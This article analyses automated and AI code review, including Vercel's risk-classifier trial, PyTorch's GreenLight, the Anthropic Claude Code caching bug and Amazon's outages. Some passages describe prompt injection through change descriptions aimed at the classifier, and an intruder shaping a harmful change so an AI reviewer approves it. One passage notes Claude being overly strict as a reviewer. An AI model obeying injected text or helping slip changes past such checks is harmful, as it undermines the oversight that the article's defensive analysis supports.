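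PyTorch has some protection after the merge, because Meta uses the library internally and the project reverts changes that break Meta's code. The playbook also proposes a waiting period before a change merges, so that the owner of the affected code can comment. If PyTorch applied this to automatically approved changes, someone other than the author could still ask whether a change was a good idea.

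An automatic approver can also be too strict. In October, PyTorch developer Edward Yang wrote on the project's developer log that Claude was "being overly aggressive as a code reviewer". He wrote guidance on when Claude should demand changes, including how to treat old problems in the surrounding code and suspected problems it can't confirm. Looser instructions would send fewer sound changes to human reviewers, but might also let more bugs through.

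Security is a more serious concern. An intruder who took over a maintainer's account would normally still need another maintainer to approve a harmful change. With GreenLight, the intruder might only need to make the change look low-risk to an AI reviewer. Because GreenLight is open source, the intruder could probably test the change on a private copy first. Restricting automatic approval to trusted authors does little to prevent this, since the intruder would be using a trusted author's account.

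PyTorch is more cautious with changes from outsiders. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) describes a tool that uses an AI agent to help an outside contributor's change pass the project's tests, but only after a maintainer has approved the change. By default, the tool stops if the contributor has altered the change since the approval. It also removes text that a maintainer could easily overlook, such as a collapsed section of the description, before the agent can read it. A person then gives the command to merge.

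## Vercel's trial of merging without a human reviewer

Vercel, which hosts websites for other companies, ran a trial of automatic approval that was closer to an experiment than Meta's report on RADAR. The company set stopping rules in advance and compared low-risk changes that skipped human review with ones that a colleague still read. Engineers reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that had it. This is good evidence that skipping review didn't cause many obvious failures, but the trial was too small to rule out rare, serious ones. The AI that approved the changes also didn't check them for bugs.

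### Approvals without comments

Vercel ran the trial in one of its oldest and largest codebases, which contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. Engineers there propose more than 400 changes a week, and before the trial a person had to approve every one. Changes took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. Vercel concluded that mandatory review "was already theater" after finding that 52% of approvals came without comments and 18% came within five minutes.

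Silent approval is common elsewhere too. Graphite, which sells code review software, reports in *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* that 46% of the changes active developers have merged since January 2023 were approved silently. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) found that 64.7% of changes in five large projects were reviewed without comments (LGTM stands for "looks good to me"). When the researchers checked reviews by hand, superficial ones were 3.5 times as common among those without comments as among those with them. But they found no significant difference between the two groups in how often people later reopened the issues behind the changes.

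A silent approval can still be a good review, since many changes have no bug to find. The median change at Google is 24 lines, which most people could read in under five minutes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which analyzes how people review AI-written changes, points out that reviewers may inspect a change without leaving a trace.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that about 14% of merged human-written changes in a sample of public GitHub projects had no recorded human review. For changes written by AI agents, that share fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the same level by early 2026. They warn that such trends are unstable. In their data, AI-written changes get either more or less independent review than human-written ones, depending on whether the person who set the agent to work counts as a reviewer.

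### Rating risk without looking for bugs

Vercel's classifier is a Gemini model that reads a change's title, description and edited lines, then labels the change high or low risk. High-risk changes affect logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure, and a person must approve them. Low-risk changes include styling, tests, documentation, refactors and features behind a switched-off flag, and software can approve those. The model must quote lines from the change before labeling it, which is meant to stop it from relying on the title. Each assessment costs about five cents.

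Whatever the model's output, a change to 100 or more files counts as high-risk, and changes to files with designated owners need a person's approval.

Vercel tuned the classifier to err towards the high label, because an unnecessary review does less harm than a missed danger. The classifier gives that label to 93% of data-integrity changes, 92% of security changes and 0.2% of styling changes. About one security change in 12 gets the low label, and a person reviews it only if one of the fixed rules applies or the author asks. The classifier also defaults to "low" if it finds no evidence of risk in the code, so it may miss a danger that comes from how other code uses the edited lines.

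The classifier doesn't check whether the code works. Suppose an engineer tidies the code that displays subscription renewal dates and accidentally swaps the day and the month. The change is a refactor, so a low label is correct under Vercel's rules, and the change can merge without any person or model looking for the mistake.

*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer service software company Intercom, describes a problem that the company's AI reviewer found in a harmless-looking change during a test on old changes. The change was a one-line edit to on-screen text, and the new text contradicted a validation check elsewhere in the code. The engineers had assumed that the reviewer was wrong. Vercel's classifier would probably have given that edit the low label.

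Vercel also sells an AI reviewer that does search for bugs and security holes. In documentation updated in September 2026, Vercel says the product "complements human review and testing". Vercel doesn't say whether it ran this reviewer on the changes that skipped human review in the trial. According to Vercel's guide to the product, customers can now choose to have low-risk changes approved automatically. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* describes a rival product that automatically approves a change only if it is low-risk and also gets a perfect score in an AI review for bugs.

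Code behind a switched-off feature flag creates another gap. It can't affect customers when it merges, so the low-risk label is reasonable at that point. But if someone later turns on the flag from a control panel, there may be no new change to review, and customers could start using code that only its author has read.

### Three phases and three stopping rules

In the first phase, the classifier labelled every change but did not affect merging. Vercel compared the labels with its own judgment and spent about three weeks revising the model's instructions. In the second phase, the classifier posted its reasoning as a comment on each change, with a link for reporting mistakes. If Vercel agreed that a label was wrong, it added the change to the classifier's tests. In the third phase, the low label was enough to approve a change, though authors could still ask for a review. Vercel's head of governance,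 risk and compliance worked on the design from the beginning. The company says that audit frameworks require a consistent approval process but do not specifically require a human reviewer.

Before it started, Vercel decided to end the trial in any of three cases:

- Engineers reverted more than 5.1% of changes, three times the usual 1.7%.
- There were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, also meant to be three times the usual number.
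- The team's opinion of the system turned negative.

Setting limits in advance made it harder to explain away a bad result. But the revert limit was very loose for low-risk changes. Reviewed low-risk changes had a revert rate of 0.39%, so unreviewed ones could have been reverted 13 times as often without reaching the 5.1% limit. That limit would have allowed 34 reverts in 671 changes. The rollback limit implies a usual rate of 2.4 rollbacks a week, while Vercel's results give the earlier rate as 2.8.

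### Faster merges and more attention to risky changes

In Vercel's trial, 671 of 1,184 low-risk changes (57%) merged without human review. The share of all changes must have been lower, because every high-risk change still needed a human reviewer. Vercel reports that 58% of changes in the codebase now merge without a human reviewer, so that figure probably comes from a later period or uses a different count.

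The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Most of the reduction seems to come from a minority of changes that used to wait for days. The median time to merge was half an hour for changes that skipped review and 2.3 hours for reviewed ones, but at the 90th percentile the difference was 58 hours. Engineers each merged 3.8 changes a week, up from 2.6, and the busiest time for merging moved from mid-afternoon to between 6 and 10 in the evening. Evening merges are convenient for authors, but fewer colleagues may be around to notice if something breaks.

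Reviewers' workload fell from 13 changes a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. Vercel attributes this increase to the lighter workload, but the classifier's warning comment may also have prompted reviewers to think about security. Braz and colleagues found that telling reviewers to look for security problems greatly increased the number they found. The share of high-risk changes that reviewers rubber-stamped hardly changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%, despite the lighter workload.

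Only one rollback during the trial involved an incident. An engineer had changed a redirect, the code that sends visitors from one web address to another. The classifier labelled the change high-risk, but a human reviewer approved it. The classifier had flagged a dangerous kind of change without finding the fault, and it gives the same label to many changes that turn out to be fine. Vercel's claim that it "caught the dangerous change, but the human let it through" therefore gives it too much credit. The incident does show that a human reviewer can approve a faulty change even after a warning.

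Intercom similarly says that people had approved all the product changes behind its past outages. That had to be true if people approved every change at the time. The outages show that human reviewers miss serious bugs, but not that an AI reviewer would miss fewer.

### What no reverts in 671 changes can show

Even if some unreviewed changes do fail, a short trial may not include one. If each change has a probability p of failing, the probability of seeing no failures in n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

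(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 671 changes, this is 0.45%. Vercel used the Wilson interval, which is slightly more cautious here, and got 0.6%. Both are below the 1% that Vercel considered safe.

At 400 changes a week, merging 58% without review means 232 unreviewed changes, so a rate of 0.45% would produce about one revert a week. That may be acceptable in exchange for faster merges, since engineers can undo most faulty low-risk changes quickly. Incidents are more serious, and the same calculation applies to them. None of the 671 changes caused a rollback. The table shows how likely a record without incidents would be at various true rates.

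| True incident rate | Chance of no incident in 671 changes | Incidents a year at 232 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 121 |
| 1 in 224 | 5% | 54 |
| 1 in 500 | 26% | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 12 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 87% | 2 |

If one in 1,000 unreviewed changes causes an incident, Vercel had about an even chance of seeing no incidents in the trial but would see about one a month afterwards. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, Vercel would need about 3,000 changes without an incident, which would take 13 weeks at this pace. Vercel made the system permanent and announced the results in April 2026, so about 8,000 more unreviewed changes have probably merged since then. An updated count of incidents would be much stronger evidence than the trial.

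The comparison with reviewed changes has the same weakness. Two reverts in 513 changes are consistent with a true revert rate of anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.4%. If review made no difference, there would be a 19% chance of both reverts falling in the reviewed group. Vercel is right that it measured no difference, but a trial of this size could have detected only a large one.

Authors also chose which low-risk changes skipped review. An engineer who felt unsure about a change could ask a colleague to read it, so the reviewed group may have contained the harder changes. Meta's figures have a similar selection effect, but it is milder here because both groups were labelled low-risk. The trial therefore supports making review optional for low-risk changes, but it provides less evidence about what would happen if authors stopped asking for review.

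Reviewers might also have improved some of the 671 changes in ways that a revert count doesn't measure. About 30% of the voluntary reviews included comments, and Vercel reports that reviewers formally requested revisions to 0.9% of low-risk changes. At that rate, they would have sent back about six of the 671. If the 0.9% is a share of all low-risk changes, including those nobody reviewed, the estimate rises to about 14. Some of those requests would have been about taste, and others might have been about bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

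### Harm that takes longer to appear

The trial may also have been too short for some faults to show up. Vercel doesn't say how long the final phase lasted, but at 400 changes a week, 1,184 low-risk changes would take about a month. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) found that when Linux developers reverted a manually written change, the median delay was 60 days. If Vercel's reverts took that long, a month-long trial would miss more than half of them. Vercel's delay is probably much shorter, because a fault on a website reaches users within hours, and Linux developers have to write and justify a new change to undo an old one.

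Many bugs last far longer. *SWE-sweep* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find bugs without a bug report, using copies of real projects that contain bugs developers later fixed. At the time of each copy, the faulty lines had been unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the fix was another 293 days away. A copy made at one moment is more likely to contain long-lived bugs, so the typical bug doesn't last two years, but some clearly do. Security holes last even longer. In a study of 11 open-source projects described in TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* (2022), they remained in the code for four years on average, from about two in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL.

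In *Agent responsibly*, Vercel warns about faults that take time to appear. One example is a cache, a temporary store of data, whose entries never expire. It passes the tests, then slowly fills the memory of the database that holds it until the database crashes. Vercel's main protection is to release every change gradually and roll it back automatically if performance gets worse. That may not help with the cache, which can behave normally until everyone has the new version.

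### When a change misleads the classifier

The classifier reads text that a change's author controls, and that text could contain instructions meant for the model, an attack known as *prompt injection*. Vercel cites research in which attackers got past 12 published defences between 71% and 100% of the time. Vercel therefore tries both to make the model harder to fool and to limit the consequences if it is wrong.

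The model has no tools, so it can't run code, open files or contact other services. It can return only one of two labels, and the software responds to each with a fixed action, either an approval or a warning comment. If the model fails or returns anything else, the change goes to a human reviewer. Changes from untrusted authors, such as first-time contributors, get a label but never automatic approval. The software also removes invisible characters before the text reaches the model. Each new version of the classifier must resist three kinds of simulated attack in Vercel's tests before it goes live.

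With this design, a misled classifier can wrongly approve a change but can't do anything else. Vercel describes the worst case as "one low-risk PR getting auto-approved", but an attacker would want a *high-risk* change approved under a low-risk label. The fixed rules are the best protection against that, because the software consults a file's owner regardless of how the change is worded. For files without a designated owner, Vercel depends on the classifier and on noticing the damage afterwards.

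The check on authors wouldn't stop an intruder who had taken over a trusted engineer's account, a weakness that PyTorch's GreenLight shares. It also wouldn't stop misleading text that a trusted engineer's AI agent had copied from a web page into the change without the engineer noticing.

### Customer.io and Rewind

Other companies have combined automatic approval with a search for bugs. At Customer.io, a maker of customer messaging software, AI approves over 60% of changes. It first rates each change's complexity, then raises the rating if the change affects a sensitive area such as permissions. Tests and rollback plans can make it more confident that a complex change is safe, but they don't lower the complexity rating.

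The system also follows data through the code. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates describes a background job that needed only a user's ID, activity count and last active date. The programmer passed along an existing data object without realising that it also held the user's name and email address, which an outside service would have stored with the rest. The tests passed, but the AI reviewer caught the problem and sent the change to a person.

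Bates reports that AI approved more than 500 changes over three months with no production incidents, and that the median time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. With no incidents in 500 changes, the true incident rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If one in 1,000 changes caused an incident, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in 500. The absence of incidents is therefore no better evidence than Vercel's, though three months gave slow faults more time to appear.

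Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, uses more than a dozen AI reviewers that each look for one kind of problem, such as a slow database operation or a leak between customers' accounts. A conventional program, which engineers wrote with AI tools and covered with tests, then applies fixed rules to the findings to determine whether the AI's approval is enough. North argues in *Review is the bottleneck now* that this makes each decision explainable to an auditor. The findings can still be wrong, but engineers can test the rules separately and read why a change qualified.

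Rewind grades a change's risk by what the reviewers find, not by its size. North gives the example of a 12-line edit that adds an index to a table of 50 million rows, which could lock the table and stop the product from working. Changes to logins, encryption, passwords and the approval rules always need a human reviewer. If an AI agent wrote a change, a person must also press the merge button. This makes someone accountable, but that person could merge the change without reading the code.

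Each review at Rewind costs about 73 cents, over 13 times as much as an assessment by Vercel's classifier. But reviewing each of Vercel's 400 weekly changes once at that price would cost only about $300 a week, so cost is a poor reason not to look for bugs in low-risk changes.

Rewind's results come from one week in which the AI couldn't approve changes and one in which it could. The AI judged about 40% of changes safe to approve alone, and North reports no reverts or incidents linked to them. At about 40 merges a day, the second week can't have included many more than 100 such approvals, and 100 approvals without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of 3%. Many of the approved changes were also routine updates to the version number of an internal library, which engineers had already tested elsewhere.

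When people also reviewed changes that the AI had approved, they agreed with the AI about 99% of the time. But if people approve 99% of all changes, software that approved everything would get the same score. Rewind could learn more by running its AI reviewers on old changes that people had rejected because of a bug and counting how many the AI would have approved.

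## Two failures in 2026, at Anthropic and Amazon

Vercel, Customer.io and Rewind reported almost no failures, so their results offer little evidence of what a company does after a harmful change gets through. Anthropic and Amazon both had to decide what to do in spring 2026. At Anthropic, a bug in Claude Code passed human review, AI review and several kinds of testing, and the company set out to improve its AI reviewer. Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in a week, one of them linked to bad advice from an AI tool, and the company reportedly required more human approval. There is little public evidence for either remedy, since Anthropic has published only one re-test and Amazon has published no tests.

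### A caching bug in Claude Code

In March and April, many users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three separate changes. The faults were in the software around the models, not in the models, as Willison (2026) points out in a piece with the same title. Two of the changes were product decisions that turned out badly, and one contained a bug.

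With each user message, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's *thinking*, the text in which it worked out its earlier steps. Anthropic caches recently used conversations, which makes the next message cheaper and faster to process. After a period of inactivity, the cache drops the conversation, and resuming it costs more. On March 26, Anthropic released a change to reduce that cost. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code would delete the old thinking once and then go back to keeping everything.

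Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request in it carried an instruction to keep only the most recent block of thinking and delete the rest. Suppose an engineer resumes a session after lunch, and Claude decides to leave an odd-looking function alone because the payment system needs it. A few messages later, Claude can still see the function but no longer has the reason for keeping it, so it may delete it. If the engineer sent a message while Claude was partway through a task, Claude lost even the thinking behind that task. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

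### Why the checks missed it

The change passed "multiple human and automated code reviews", unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or Claude wrote the change.

The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. To catch it, a test would have had to simulate that idle time and then send at least two messages, because deleting old thinking on the first message was intended. The bug was also hard to find by reading the code, because it arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of conversations, the thinking feature and Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude. A reviewer who looked only at the edited lines could easily have missed it. Most of the private-code bugs in CRBugBench were also not visible in the changed lines.

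Internal use gave false reassurance. Anthropic was running an internal experiment on message queuing, so staff were not using quite the same product as customers. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed thinking also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The checks were less thorough than the list suggests, because several could have worked as designed without ever testing the faulty case.

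Customer complaints eventually exposed the problem. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Gaugr, a software vendor's blog, reports that by mid-April a senior director at the chipmaker AMD had complained publicly that Claude had become too unreliable for complex engineering work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the product and which features they relied on. That made the reports hard to interpret. Anthropic had started investigating in early March, before this bug existed, and at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

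Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the caching bug. It fixed the bug on April 10, 15 days after releasing it. The company credits users who sent reports from inside the product or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce.

### Re-running the reviewer on the faulty change

During the investigation, Anthropic ran its AI reviewer again on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the other code repositories it needed for complete context, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then began adding support for extra repositories to its reviewer and promised to release the improved version to customers.

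Anthropic probably means that both models had the extra repositories. If so, the added context wasn't enough on its own, since Opus 4.6 still missed the bug. Anthropic's human reviewers missed it too, though they could presumably have opened the same repositories. Opus 4.7 might have found the bug from the original repository alone, but Anthropic doesn't report that result, so it's unclear how much the extra context mattered.

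This was a replay of a single incident, so it is weaker evidence than even the small replays at Anthropic and Datadog. Anthropic also doesn't say how many times it ran each model. If each model had a 50% chance of finding the bug on any run, running each once would produce this result a quarter of the time. Opus 4.6's miss is unsurprising, since it found only 36% of the escaped bugs in CRBugBench.

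The re-test also doesn't show the downside of more context. A reviewer that reads several repositories has more places to find suspicious code, and Anthropic doesn't report what else Opus 4.7 flagged. It is also unclear whether Anthropic could have used this set-up in time. It released Opus 4.7 on April 16, three weeks after the bug, although its staff had spent a few weeks before the release preparing Claude Code for the model.

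Even so, the re-test suggests that at least one current model could, without a hint from an outage or a customer, identify a serious bug that several human and AI reviewers had let through. This assumes that Anthropic's instructions to the model gave nothing away.

### Two bad decisions that worked as designed

| Change | In effect | Days | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | 34 | Product decision |
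| Old thinking deleted on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | 15 | Bug |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 to April 20 | 4 | Product decision |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and told users. Most users kept the new default, but many complained that the product seemed less intelligent. Anthropic eventually decided that the change was the wrong trade-off. The code worked as intended, so an AI reviewer looking for bugs would have found none.

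The April 16 change added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The line limited Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Nobody could have worked out the 3% drop by reading the line, though a reviewer might have asked why the limit was 25 words.

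A perfect bug-finder would therefore have stopped only one of the three changes, and the one that lasted longest would still have gone out. Anthropic's other remedies address the kinds of changes a bug-finder would miss. The company now tests every change to the system prompt on each model separately. It releases changes that might make Claude less capable gradually, after a waiting period. More staff will use the exact version that customers have, which might also have exposed the caching bug sooner.

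### What failed at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The worst, on March 5, lasted about six hours. Shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details. Amazon attributed it at the time to "a software code deployment" (Fortune, 2026).

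More detail comes from internal documents obtained by Business Insider. NDTV summarises them:

| Date | What happened | Reported cause | Reported lost orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Wrong delivery times at checkout, with about 1.6 million errors | In part, Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q | 120,000 |
| March 5 | Six-hour outage | A change released without the formal documentation and approval process | 6.3 million |

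The documents also describe a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a digest of the Business Insider article, gives several causes. Some updates spread widely because the systems distributing them lacked safeguards. In other cases, engineers needed hours to repair corrupted data. Amazon already required two people to authorise some code changes, but that control was sometimes "either lacking or bypassed".

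### What part AI played

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, devoted a weekly operations meeting on March 10 to the outages. The Financial Times saw the briefing note and reported on it in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. An early version of the note listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents. Roytburg reports that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. The deletion alone doesn't show whether Amazon removed the phrase because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

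Amazon published a rebuttal on March 11, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls this user error and blames its own systems for letting the mistake spread too far. It adds that the Financial Times has corrected some of its original claims.

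The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. If an engineer asks an AI tool how to change a delivery setting, gets a wrong answer and types in the change by hand, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. The incident was probably the one on March 2, since the Business Insider documents link that one to Q. Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because its own account includes a wrong inference by an AI tool. But if the rest of its account is right, AI had no part in the March 5 outage, when Amazon lost over 50 times as many orders as on March 2.

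Amazon has also denied a broader link. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, drawing on The Register, reports that the company had seen no "compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools" and stood by this in March. Counting the incidents that involved AI can't settle the question, because if engineers used AI for 80% of their changes, about 80% of incidents would involve AI even if it added no risk. To settle it, Amazon would have to publish incident rates for similar changes made with and without AI.

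### The rule Amazon adopted

The Financial Times reported that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Other outlets repeated this, including The Decoder in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It told Canadian Occupational Safety, for *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, that it was inaccurate to say engineers needed senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change.

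There is better evidence for a different rule, a 90-day "code safety reset" that Treadwell announced, according to NDTV. It covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change to these systems, record the change in an internal approval tool, and use automated checks based on Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Amazon's rebuttal doesn't mention the reset, but the denial is consistent with it because the reset applied to every change to those systems, whether or not anyone had used AI.

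A rule based on which system is being changed is also more sensible than one based on AI use. Engineers would often have to declare that AI had helped, and someone who read an AI tool's advice and then typed the change might not think to do so. The outdated-wiki incident could have escaped a sign-off rule this way. A list of critical systems doesn't depend on such a declaration, and neither does the protection of certain parts of Claude Code.

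Amazon had already added one human check after a December 2025 interruption to a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. The incident involved Kiro, an AI coding tool. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and began requiring peer review for access to production systems. Such a review limits which people and tools can touch a running service, but it doesn't approve each change. Last Week in AWS's *Amazon's Fastest-Shipping Product Is Now Blog Posts Correcting the Financial Times* dates Amazon's rebuttal of the reporting on that incident to about February 20, three weeks before its rebuttal on the retail outages.

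If the reset began in March, it ended around June. Amazon doesn't appear to have said whether it extended the rules or whether incidents fell. Its leaders have since put more emphasis on AI. In October, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. It told engineers that AI would be at the centre of software engineering, whatever the best practices turned out to be. The memo recommends judging engineers by long-term results. It describes counts of code changes and reviews as deeply flawed measures, though it says they have so far tracked useful output well.

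### Better review or more approval

The two companies' responses partly overlapped. Anthropic also changed its testing and release process, and at Amazon, Treadwell planned longer-term safeguards that would include AI agents as well as fixed rules. But Amazon's immediate response in March was to add a reviewer, while by October the Claude Code team was letting some changes merge without human approval.

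Anthropic's failure is some evidence against relying on extra approvals. Several human reviews failed to stop the caching bug, and another reviewer with the same information might well have missed it too. In a re-test, a model given more of the codebase did find the bug, but a test on one bug can't show how many others the improved reviewer will catch.

The bypassed approvals at Amazon are a good reason to enforce the existing rule, but they don't show that a second reader would have recognised the faults. The March 5 change reportedly went out without the formal process. If an engineer could release it without review, neither a better AI reviewer nor a second human would have helped. The direct remedy is software that blocks the release of unapproved changes, similar to the check Google makes before it starts a program with access to sensitive data. Reports on the reset say that engineers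 had to use the approval tool, but not whether they could still bypass it.

In the outdated-wiki incident, a second reviewer would have helped only if they knew the advice was wrong or checked it. Someone who worked on that system every day might have known, while a more senior engineer from another team might not. Microsoft's data on review comments also suggest that reviewers are more useful when they know the code. Anthropic's remedy of adding context carries a risk, too. More context helped Opus 4.7, but Amazon's AI tool went wrong because of the context it had. Code repositories are a safer source of context than wikis because the code is what runs, while a wiki page may be years out of date.

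The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, as saying of people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. Brandwine wants the person who deploys an agent to remain responsible for what it does, and Amazon gives each agent its own identity so that logs show which agent acted for whom. Tracing responsibility this way helps investigators after an outage and may make engineers more careful beforehand, but it doesn't detect faulty changes.

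Brandwine's argument rests on an analogy and is about approving agents' actions, which may come much faster than code changes. Still, it fits Vercel's finding that many reviewers approved changes within minutes and without comment. It is a stronger argument against requiring sign-off on every AI-assisted change than against the reset. Under the reset, two reviewers see only changes to critical systems, for 90 days, so they have less time to grow careless and more reason to pay attention.

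A fall in outages after the reset would not prove that it worked. Amazon acted after an unusually bad week, and the following weeks would probably have been calmer anyway. The reset also added documentation and automated checks along with the second reviewer. To separate their effects, Amazon could run an incident replay with harmless changes mixed in, and compare how many faults one person, two people and an AI reviewer catch. This would directly compare the two companies' remedies.

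## Experiments on whether a second check misses the same bugs

Amazon responded to its outages by requiring a second human reviewer, and the Claude Code team has several copies of Claude check each other's findings. Both companies count on the second check to catch much of what the first misses. In experiments, the second check catches some of those bugs, but usually fewer than it would if the two checks made unrelated mistakes. Adding a model from another company helps in some tests and not in others. A person who starts from an AI reviewer's comments may also overlook bugs the AI missed.

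### What correlated errors cost

Suppose two reviewers each catch 70 of every 100 bugs. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer catches 21 of the 30 bugs the first one missed, and 9 get past both. This assumes that the bugs the first reviewer misses are no harder than average for the second. Usually they are harder, so the errors are correlated and more than 9 bugs get past both.

The correlation, ρ, is 0 when errors are independent. For two reviewers with the same detection rate, it is 1 when they miss exactly the same bugs. If the reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of all bugs, the share that both miss is:

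m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this standard formula to study AI models that check each other. If each reviewer misses 30% of bugs and the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195. That is 19.5% of bugs, more than twice the 9% that both would miss if their errors were independent.

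| Error correlation | Bugs that both reviewers miss | Extra bugs the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

Errors can be correlated even if the reviewers share no bias. Suppose half of all bugs are easy and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 45%. Each reviewer catches 70% overall, but about 15% of bugs get past both, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.3. Replacing one reviewer with a different model won't reduce the correlation if the same bugs are hard for the new model.

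Making the second reviewer more accurate can help as much as making it more independent. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, raising the second reviewer's detection rate from 70% to 80% would cut the bugs that both miss from 19.5% to about 15%. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 instead would have almost the same effect.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before AI in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether they do.

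Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. The published statistics imply that independent errors would have produced only about 126 tests on which more than one program failed.

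About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student handled only one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson warned that they had tested only one problem, and they did not conclude that the technique was useless. Some of the technique's supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson wrote *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

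*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI models instead of students. Each of 23 models tried to write the missile program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these 48 programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their errors were independent.

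The most common mistake was in computing the smallest circle that encloses three points. AI agents from several companies computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary. The mistake appeared in all three languages. A model that makes this mistake when writing code may well accept it when reviewing code.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 failed tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, so outvoting it produced much of the gain.

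In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Among programs that passed basic tests, average reliability was 88%, and a majority vote among five programs raised it to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24%.

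Varying the instructions given to the models made almost no difference. This is a reason to doubt that giving copies of one model different tasks makes them independent reviewers, although Nogueira and colleagues tested models on writing code, not reviewing it. No combination of models beat the best single model, which was right 98% of the time. Several of the twelve models were small or old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

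### Shared errors outside code

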